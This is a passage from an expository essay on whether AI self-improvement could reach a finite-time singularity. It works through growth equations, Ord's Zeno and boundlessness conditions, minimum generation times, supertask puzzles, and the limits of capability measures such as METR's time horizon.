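Why would r be above 1 at all? Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which pushes r down. The usual case for a higher exponent starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

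In this model A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. The exponent β is above 0 because later ideas are harder to find, which economists call the "fishing-out" effect.

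With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, and technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, the growth rate of technology therefore settles at λn/β per cent a year.

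AI changes the model by supplying the researchers. Let A now measure how efficiently AI software turns computing power into research work, and let C be the computing power available. The labour supply is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the power law again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means the extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give the exponent 1.2 used above. If the same research depended on a fixed human workforce, r would be 0.6, and with the same k and A₀ the measure would have reached only about 16 by year 7.14. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, even full automation gives only r = 0.8 and no singular date. Whether there is a singular date therefore depends on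 the measured values of λ and β.

If λ equals β and buying more computers makes C grow exponentially, the growth rate of A keeps rising, but A is still finite on every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general rule that the measure cannot reach infinity in finite time if the exponent is 1 or less and the multiplier in front stays bounded. The rule applies here because an exponentially growing C is bounded over any finite period.

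The case is different if computing power grows because AI improves. Davidson and colleagues include this loop by letting the economy reinvest its output in chips. In their model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, whereas automating 8% only doubles the steady rate. These figures are low because they assume that the tasks left to humans do not hold back everything else, though they think such bottlenecks are important in reality.

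The quantity that becomes infinite in the research model is also narrower than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. Ord notes that if A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI that can do research about as well as a human does a growing amount of work. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent.

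### Type I and Type II explosions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones give examples of two types of growth explosion. In what they call a Type I explosion, growth rates rise forever but stay finite. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in producing goods. Output is then A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is capital. If people save a share s of output and capital doesn't wear out, capital grows at the rate sA and output grows at g + sA, where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 2% and sA starts at 5%, output grows at 7% a year at first, 12% a year after about 35 years and 22% a year after about 70. The growth rate has no upper limit, but both it and output are finite at every date.

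In the Type II example, machines do all the research as well. New ideas then arrive at the rate K × A^φ, where φ (phi) is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find. Capital grows along with ideas, so Aghion and colleagues first replace K with A, which gives dA/dt = A^(1+φ). This is the power law with k = 1 and r = 1 + φ, and its singular date is 1/(φA₀^φ). They then show that the full model, in which capital grows by its own rule, also has a singular date.

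A Type II explosion can occur with only partial automation. In another version of the model, machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and φ is 1/2. The explosion then follows if the exponent on A in goods production is above 1/2. The published proof of the general result contained a mistake. In notes on his own copy, Charles Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof, and links to another from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

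Type I growth is a potential infinity, but it isn't the only kind. Ordinary exponential growth also eventually passes every level, though its growth rate stays constant.

Type II growth is harder to classify as a potential or actual infinity. The definition requires an actual infinity, but Aghion and colleagues derive from their equation only that A "exceeds any finite value before date t\*". This is a potential infinity, and it doesn't imply that output is ever infinite. They nearly acknowledge the gap when they write that incomes "essentially become infinite". Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, keep the stronger wording, "infinite output in finite time". It would be more accurate to call growth Type II when there is a date before which output passes every finite level. The proofs already establish this, so they would still hold under the weaker definition.

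The loose wording also affects how economists read other writers. Aghion and colleagues associate Good and Vinge with "infinite intelligence in finite time", although neither man's argument needs it, and they class Vinge's prediction as Type II. They have better grounds for classing Kurzweil's singularity, which he dates to about 2045, as Type I.

Even if one quantity becomes infinite, another that depends on it may grow only a little. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that makes some tasks almost infinitely productive but can't improve the rest, perhaps because the laws of thermodynamics prevent it. If the economy needs both kinds of task, the second kind limits output. Suppose output is 1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b), where a and b are the productivities of two halves of the economy. When both are 1, output is 1. If a goes to infinity while b stays at 1, output rises towards 2, so a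 singularity in half of the economy would at most double total output.

### A test for any growth equation

The power law forces a choice between exponential growth or less and a singular date, with nothing in between. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of formula. He considers dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Time is distance divided by speed, so a small climb dA takes dA/f(A). The climb from A₀ to a level c takes

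∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to c

If f is reasonably well behaved, this time is finite for every finite c. The equation has a singular date if and only if the time also stays finite as c goes to infinity, which means that the integral from A₀ to infinity converges. The integral then equals t\*. For f(A) = 0.7A^1.2 and A₀ = 1, the integral is 5/0.7, or about 7.14 years, as before.

The equation dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, fails this test. The time A takes to reach level c is log(log c) minus a constant. This time grows very slowly as c increases, but it has no limit, so A does not reach infinity at a finite date. The solution, A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ), is a double exponential, so growth is still super-exponential. Starting from 2, A is about 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and 3 × 10¹⁶ at t = 4.

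| f(A) | How A grows | Singular date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | like t² | No |
| A | like eᵗ | No |
| A log A | like e^(eᵗ) | No |
| A (log A)² | like e^(1/(t\* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | like 1/(t\* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | like −log(t\* − t) | Yes |

In the last row, if A starts at 0, the singular date is t = 1, but A is still just above 9 when only a ten-thousandth of the time is left. It passes every higher level in the remaining time.

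An equation with a singular date can grow more slowly, over the range a forecaster cares about, than one without. Starting from A = 10, growth at 0.7A log A, which has no singular date, reaches a million in 2.6 years, while growth at 0.7A^1.2, which has one, takes 4.1. The equation without a singular date also reaches ten trillion sooner, and the other overtakes it only at about 10²³. If the ceiling is below that, the equation without a singular date reaches the ceiling first.

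Ord suggests that a growth rate like A log A could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had favoured the same formula, partly because it avoids a singular date. Ord admits that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow when the equation is continuous. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singular date back, while duplicated effort or harder problems could easily slow growth to exponential or below. He argues that the zone becomes much wider once a model includes the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes.

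Data from a finite period can't settle whether the integral converges. If f(A) equals A² up to a billion and a billion times A after that, the measure at first grows exactly as if it were heading for a singularity, but from a billion on it grows exponentially and there is no singular date. Conversely, growth could be exponential up to a billion and singular afterwards. Ord gives a more realistic case, in which some measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who assumed a power law would infer a singular date. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in a year and 3 trillion-fold in two years, but it would be finite on every date.

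For the same reason, ruling out a singularity is not enough to make AI safe. Jafari and colleagues propose controls on AI development, such as caps on power use, that would rule one out by keeping the integral divergent. But the integral also diverges for a growth rate of A log A, which makes capability grow doubly exponentially, and limiting a system to that rate would not make it safe. Their other proposal, controls that keep capability below a stated finite level, addresses the safety concern much better.

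### What happens at the singular date

The solution in the worked example, 1/(1 − 0.14t)⁵, has no value at t\* because its denominator is zero there, as is the denominator of 1/(10 − t) at year 10. After t\* the formula gives meaningless values, such as a capability of about −40,000 in year 8. Mathematicians say that the solution exists only before t\*. The equation relates A to its rate of growth, both of which must be finite, and no finite value at t\* would continue the curve. Assigning A the value ∞ at t\* would also require a new rule for what A does next.

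Under some definitions of a singularity, the measure can stay finite. Jafari and colleagues also count cases where capability approaches a finite threshold while its rate of change goes to infinity. For example, the slope of the curve A(t) = 2 − √(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, while its height approaches 2.

Physicists often meet infinities of this sort. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two point masses grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks to zero. Real bodies have a size and collide first, so nobody expects to measure an infinite force. The infinity appears where the point-mass idealisation no longer applies. Ord reads the growth equations in the same way, holding that some factor the model leaves out must take over before t\*.

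Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that Heinz von Foerster and his coauthors fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of the world's population and announced in 1960 that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Their curve was close to the power law with r = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and under the formula it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

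Shendruk finds that the formula worked until the 1990s. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion, which the formula predicted for about 2005. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep it in check. These limits took effect when there were only two or three times as many people as in 1960, so the population fell below the formula's prediction decades before the singular date. If the limit had been a million times the starting population, this would have happened only in the last few months.

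## Can infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time?

Mathematically, infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. This requirement is easy to miss in the growth equations because they represent improvement as continuous. In practice, AI developers design, train and test a system, then use it to help build the next one, and each such round has its own generation time.

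### Halving the time for each doubling

In the simplest case, the one behind Chalmers's accelerating machines, computers double in speed every two years until AI systems running on them take over the research that makes them faster. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so speed passes every finite level within 4 years.

Nearly all the doublings come at the end. A day before the end of year 4, the computers have doubled in speed only ten times, and a second before the end, 26 times. Infinitely many doublings would have to fit into that last second. From the 90th on, each would have to take less time than light takes to cross an atom.

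*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes this example to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, though his own model had no separate rounds. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing power halved every four years and that the pace of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. He also assumed that people spent a fixed sum each year on artificial ones. If that sum could at first buy a tenth of the human scientists' capacity, his equations reached an "infinity point" in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they reached it in under five years, and with a tenth of the spending, in more than 21.

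Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations are breaking down, and conceded that "infinity is a bit high". He forecast growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. In his equations the scientific community reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before the infinity point, so the forecast doesn't depend on those last weeks.

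### How quickly must the rounds shrink?

A singularity doesn't require each round to take half as long as the last. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce one. He first let computer speed grow exponentially with the world's knowledge, but decided this was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He then found that a singularity still occurs if speed grows as the square of knowledge, but that growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge.

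Infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, … years, and their total grows without limit, so the machines never complete infinitely many rounds. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8, … years, and infinitely many fit into about 3.3 years.

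Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) narrowed the gap between these cases. A speed-up of n log n at round n is still slightly too small to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, while n(log n)² is enough. Multiplying n log n by log log n, then by log log log n, and so on, brings it closer to the threshold without crossing it.

### The two conditions

Ord's paper turns this into a theorem about any loop made of separate rounds. The nth round takes a time Tₙ and raises the capability measure A by some finite amount. There is a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

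- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number. Ord calls this the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher who devised paradoxes about motion.
- The gains in A add up to infinity, so that A would pass any level after enough rounds. This is the "boundlessness condition".

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A cannot exceed a fixed limit, even after infinitely many rounds.

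Now suppose that both conditions hold, and let t\* be the sum of the generation times. For any finite level c, some round takes A past c, and that round finishes before t\* because the later rounds still take some time. So A passes every finite level before t\*.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with a pair of loops. In one, round n takes, say, 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity, so this loop has no singularity.

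In the other loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up to infinity, so this loop does have a singularity. Yet a year before the singularity, after roughly 10²⁰⁰ rounds, A has risen by only about 461, and a day before, by about 1,050. For anyone worried about powerful AI, the loop with no singularity is therefore far more concerning.

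### Doubling time and generation time

Forecasters often track the doubling time, which is how long a measure takes to double. It depends on both the length of each round and the size of the gain. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A every two seconds.

This makes the doubling time a poor guide to whether a singularity is coming. Suppose every round takes exactly one year, and A grows 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six and a half weeks. These figures halve each time, like the rounds in Solomonoff's series, so they add up to two years. That sum doesn't predict a singularity after two years, because it counts only one doubling from each year, while the second year contains two doublings, the third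 four and the fourth eight. After ten years A is still finite, having grown by a factor of about 10³⁰⁸.

Rounds of fixed length rule out a singularity because a gain contributes nothing to research until the next round begins. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² a year. If the growth is continuous, A approaches infinity as the first year ends. In yearly rounds, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is roughly doubly exponential growth. Annual and continuous compound interest differ in the same way, but by much less.

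Sometimes the rounds are short enough that a continuous equation describes the process well enough. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. But rounds of AI development can take months or years.

A singularity can occur even if improvement comes in separate steps at random times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models research as a series of ideas, each raising capability and so shortening the average wait for the next. Suppose each idea doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. With the paper's illustrative growth exponent, each wait is on average 24% shorter than the one before, and infinitely many ideas arrive within an average of 19 months.

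Li and colleagues then add a fixed delay before each gain in capability starts to help research. This removes the singularity, however short the delay. During each delay period, researchers use capability from an earlier period. That capability is finite, so they can add only a finite amount before the period ends. In the version without randomness, growth becomes doubly exponential instead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that such a delay becomes the limiting factor as research speeds up.

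### Solomonoff's series with a shortest round

If no round can take less than some minimum time, infinitely many rounds can't fit into a finite time, and there is no singularity. Suppose the minimum in Solomonoff's series is one week. The first seven rounds are unaffected and finish about eleven days before the end of year 4. The eighth would have taken less than six days, but it now takes a week, as does every later round. By the end of year 4, eight rounds are complete and computers are 256 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed grows exponentially, doubling every week.

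The table shows the effect of other minimum times.

| Shortest possible round | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16 times | 64 times |
| One month | 64 times | about 260,000 times |
| One week | 256 times | about 10¹⁸ times |
| One day | 2,048 times | about 10¹¹³ times |
| No minimum | no value | no value |

At year 4, a computer whose rounds of improvement take at least a day is 128 times as fast as one whose rounds take at least six months. At year 5, it is more than 10¹¹¹ times as fast. By then the one-day series would require a speedup of 10¹¹³ times, which no real computer could achieve, so some other limit would stop it first. Knowing only that a minimum exists is enough to rule out a singularity but is almost no help in forecasting year 5.

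Observers wouldn't learn the minimum round length from the early rounds either. If the minimum is a week, the series matches the singular series exactly until six days before the end of year 4.

Ord thinks a similar course is plausible for AI. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would shorten and growth would be super-exponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability approached a ceiling. The faster exponential assumes that each round improves capability by the same proportion. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once rounds stopped shortening. If the proportion kept rising, growth could stay super-exponential even with a minimum round length, but capability still couldn't reach infinity in a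 finite time.

### What sets the minimum?

The length of a round depends on what it improves. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, in seconds.

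The fast loops would make a singularity more likely if they could continue on their own, but Ord doubts that they can. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some improvements, but the model stays the same and the gains soon run out. To go further, developers have to train a new model, which takes longer. New chips take longer still, because someone has to manufacture them. Experiments also take time, and a faster mind can't always speed them up. To learn how a model behaves after a month of training, researchers have to train it for a month or find a quicker test.

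AI could shorten many of these steps. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 analysis Ord discusses, considered AI systems that make training faster for each new generation. If these gains were large enough and continued indefinitely, infinitely many generations would take a finite total time. Neither they nor Ord expects this to happen. Ord thinks each kind of loop has some minimum duration, even after large reductions.

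He gives no measurements to support this judgement, but the claim that rounds can't become arbitrarily short needs little defence, since every physical process takes some time. The minimum length of a round is much harder to estimate. It could be months if every round requires a full training run, or days if developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters would learn more about the years ahead from those figures than from arguing over whether the equations have a singularity.

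### Zeno's runner and Thomson's lamp

If rounds have no minimum length, a loop of separate rounds would have to complete a supertask, an infinite series of actions in a finite time, to reach a singularity at date t\*. At any time before t\*, only finitely many rounds have finished, so the series is only potentially infinite. By t\* all of them have finished, which makes it an actual infinity. Growth that passes every level without a singular date doesn't require a supertask, because at every date some rounds remain.

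The oldest example is Zeno's. To finish a race, a runner has to cover half the track, then half of what remains, and so on without a final stretch, so it seems that nobody can finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) explains that "complete" can mean either performing the last step or performing every step. For finite tasks, the two are equivalent. Zeno's runner performs every step, although there is no last one, and so reaches the end.

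Bertrand Russell thought the same might be true of separate actions. He imagined a man whose skill improves so quickly that each task takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series for computers. The infinite series of tasks would then take only twice as long as the first task, and Russell called completing it merely "medically impossible".

Thomson (1954) replied in *Tasks and Super-Tasks* that Russell had assumed what he needed to explain: "An infinity of possible machines is not the possibility of an infinity-machine." For any number n, we can imagine the man becoming able to do n tasks in two minutes and then improving enough to do n + 1, but it doesn't follow that we can imagine him having made all of these improvements.

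Thomson also tried to prove that supertasks are impossible. In his example, a lamp is off, and someone presses its button after one minute, again after another half-minute, again after a quarter, and so on. Each press switches the lamp on or off. Thomson argued that after two minutes the lamp can't be on, because every time it came on the person switched it off again. It can't be off either, because every time it went off the person switched it back on. But a lamp has to be one or the other.

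In *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, Benacerraf (1962) identified the mistake in Thomson's argument. The instructions specify the lamp's state at every moment before the two minutes are up, and Thomson's reasons apply only to those moments. They don't determine whether the lamp is on or off at two minutes, so either outcome is consistent with the instructions.

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton later described a mechanism for each outcome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A metal ball bounces on a plate, each bounce taking half as long as the last, and comes to rest after infinitely many bounces. If contact between the ball and the plate closes a circuit, the lamp ends up on, and if contact breaks the circuit, it ends up off. Each mechanism settles the lamp's final state by adding physical details that Thomson's description left out.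 Real balls are made of atoms and stop after finitely many bounces, so the example doesn't show that a real ball could do this.

### Which system would exist at t\*?

Suppose that both of Ord's conditions hold and that each AI system, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, shuts down after building the next. None of the numbered systems is running at t\*, because each has already shut down. If some further system is running at t\*, none of the numbered systems built it, since each built only its numbered successor. Chalmers's induction over generations of machines has the same gap at stage ω, the first stage after all the finite ones.

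The steps are even compatible with no AI running at t\*. In a puzzle by John Littlewood, later developed by Sheldon Ross, someone puts balls 1 to 10 into a jar and takes out ball 1, then puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and continues at increasing speed. The number of balls in the jar rises by nine each time and passes every finite number. But every ball comes out at some stage, so unless balls can jump back in, the jar is empty at the end. A quantity can therefore pass every finite level before a given time and be zero at that time.

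The story could also be about a single program that rewrites itself. If each line eventually stops changing, it would be natural to say that the program at t\* consists of the settled lines, though that is still an extra assumption, and the program might be infinitely long. If a setting is on in every odd-numbered version and off in every even-numbered one, it never settles, and the rewrites don't determine its state at t\*, just as the switching doesn't determine the final state of Thomson's lamp.

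Modellers sometimes fill this gap by definition. In their model of randomly timed ideas, Li and colleagues set capability equal to ∞ from the moment of explosion onwards. This convention is legitimate for studying when the explosion happens, but it doesn't establish what exists afterwards. Claims about the mind that a singularity would produce also need a further premise connecting the system at t\* to the series. Even if every system in the series is loyal to its makers, or every one can still make mistakes, it doesn't follow that the same is true of a system at t\*.

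The puzzle doesn't show that infinitely many rounds are impossible, and it doesn't affect Ord's theorem, which concerns only what happens before t\*. Benacerraf claimed only to have refuted Thomson's arguments against supertasks, not to have shown that supertasks are possible. He also doubted that we could describe any circumstances that would justify saying someone had completed one.

He did mention one way to prove that supertasks are logically impossible, by showing that a minimum length of time is part of the meaning of "task", but he suspected that no such proof would work. For AI, a minimum set by physics or engineering is enough to rule out infinitely many rounds in a finite time, whatever "task" means. With a minimum of one week, the machine at year 4 of Solomonoff's series is the ninth generation, built by the eighth.

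## What would it mean for a capability score to become infinite?

A capability score can become infinite because of its scale rather than anything remarkable in the machine, as in Hutter's example of rescaled chess scores. The scale also changes how growth looks. The Elo scores that rank chess players are based on a simpler number, strength, chosen so that a player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of beating them. The Elo score is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in strength.

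If a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year, its Elo score rises linearly, while its strength grows exponentially, by about 33% a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess to show that there may be no fact about which description is right. The same problem affects intelligence in general. Even if researchers agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to agree on how to turn that ranking into numbers.

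A singular date is harder to remove by changing the scale. Suppose strength, A, starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A². Its logarithm, B, then follows dB/dt = e^B. Both equations have a singular date at t = 1 because they describe the same process on two scales. B is much smaller than A, but it also passes every finite level before then.

### When perfect reliability looks like infinity

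Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A similar measure for an AI system is the average number of actions it takes per mistake. If the system gets 90% of its actions right, that number is 10. Suppose its success rate then rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Reliability | Actions per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
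| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is 100 times the earlier example of a finite-time singularity, 1/(10 − t). The formula is undefined at month 10, but the reliability column still has a value there, which means that the system has stopped making mistakes.

The infinite score means that, for any number of actions, the system would complete them all without a mistake. It doesn't require the system to have done infinitely many things. The claim is therefore about a potential infinity, even though it appears on the scale as a single infinite value.

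No finite test could confirm that a score is infinite. If a system completes 1,000 independent actions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, which supports only a score of at least about 330.

### Which infinities belong to the scale?

Ord borrows a distinction from physics for such cases. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which an infinity appeared at the event horizon, its outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a "coordinate singularity", an infinity produced by the way Schwarzschild had labelled points in space and time. The singularity at the centre is "essential", because no change of coordinates removes it.

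The infinity in the reliability table is a coordinate singularity in this sense. To compare scales more generally, Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Chess strength and Elo are similar, so either both have a singular date or neither does. Actions per mistake and percentage reliability are not similar, because percentage reliability can't exceed 100%.

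This condition is useful, but it can't identify an essential singularity by itself. Any measure A that grows without bound can be replaced by A/(1 + A), which never passes 1, so no singularity survives every change of scale. Physicists can appeal to the curvature of space-time, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but AI researchers have no equivalent for intelligence. A forecaster who thinks an infinity is more than an artefact of the scale therefore has to say what the scale counts. If it counts hours of research work already done, an infinite value would require infinitely many hours, whereas an infinite number of actions per mistake requires only a machine that makes no mistakes.

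Two measures can also disagree because one covers less than the other. Ord's example is effective compute, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An AI with unlimited effective compute could solve many problems but might still do poorly at work that no algorithm can score, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

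### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known capability measure that could go to infinity. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work unattended.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

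p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and 0 into one half, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. This task length, h, is the time horizon.

On these tasks, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every 6.8 months. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

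### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If an AI succeeds at nearly all of them, its horizon is longer than the longest tasks and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

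Longer tasks take a lot of skilled work to add. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. METR also can't make a long task by joining short ones together. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

Some work is also hard to score, however long or short the task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

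Even the existing time horizons depend heavily on how METR estimates human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about 4.3 months, so an error in the horizons matters less to a forecaster than an error in the trend.

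The horizon also depends on the tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to unusual machine-learning problems, puts it at 14.5 hours. Horizons can also be shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from inside Google.

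Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress, even on one set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimating how difficult each task was for the AIs as well as how long it took people. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

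### What an infinite horizon would show

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a future AI could have an infinite time horizon, but warn that this "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI". It would mean that the AI could complete tasks of any length, at the chosen success rate, if human experts could complete them too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and equates an infinite horizon with perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. Which claim is right depends on how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

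Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an AI working on a task has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The horizon h is then a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). An AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If this model applied to the 27-hour horizon, the AI would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The horizon could become infinite only if the chance of failure per minute fell to zero, so on this model an infinite horizon does mean perfect reliability.

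Under METR's curve, much less impressive systems can have an infinite horizon. The formula implies that the log odds of success on a task of length t are α − β log t, so the horizon is e^(α/β). In the following table, the AI succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks in every case, and only β changes.

| β | Success on 1,000-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.9% | 58 hours |
| 0.05 | 51.5% | 3,300 hours |
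| 0.025 | 55.8% | 11 million hours |
| 0 | 60% | infinite |

The AI in the last row succeeds at 60% of tasks at every length, so its 50% horizon is infinite, but it doesn't reach 80% success at any length. The success rate on 1,000-hour tasks rises by only 17 percentage points from the first row to the last.

Ord finds that his half-life model fits the data about as well as METR's curve and is simpler. But some evidence suggests that repeated chances of failure don't fully explain the results. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. So a system can have a 50% success rate even if it can't do many of the tasks at all, and there is no obvious reason why an infinite 50% horizon would rule this out.

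Even perfect reliability on every task in METR's domains would leave other abilities untested. Ord mentions creativity, continual learning and the ability to learn from few examples. Another system might still solve harder problems of the same kind, or use far less computing power. Since the horizon measures the length of tasks, an infinite horizon doesn't imply that each round of AI improvement would take less time than the last.

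Kwa and colleagues add that if such an AI is ever developed, the horizon's trend will have "an asymptote at the date of AGI deployment", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. This doesn't quite follow, because the horizon could jump from 100 hours for one AI to infinity for its successor. Forecasters would have a curve to extrapolate only if the horizon climbed gradually.

### The AI 2027 model

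Some forecasters have assumed a gradual rise in capability. In April 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes largely automated during 2027. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

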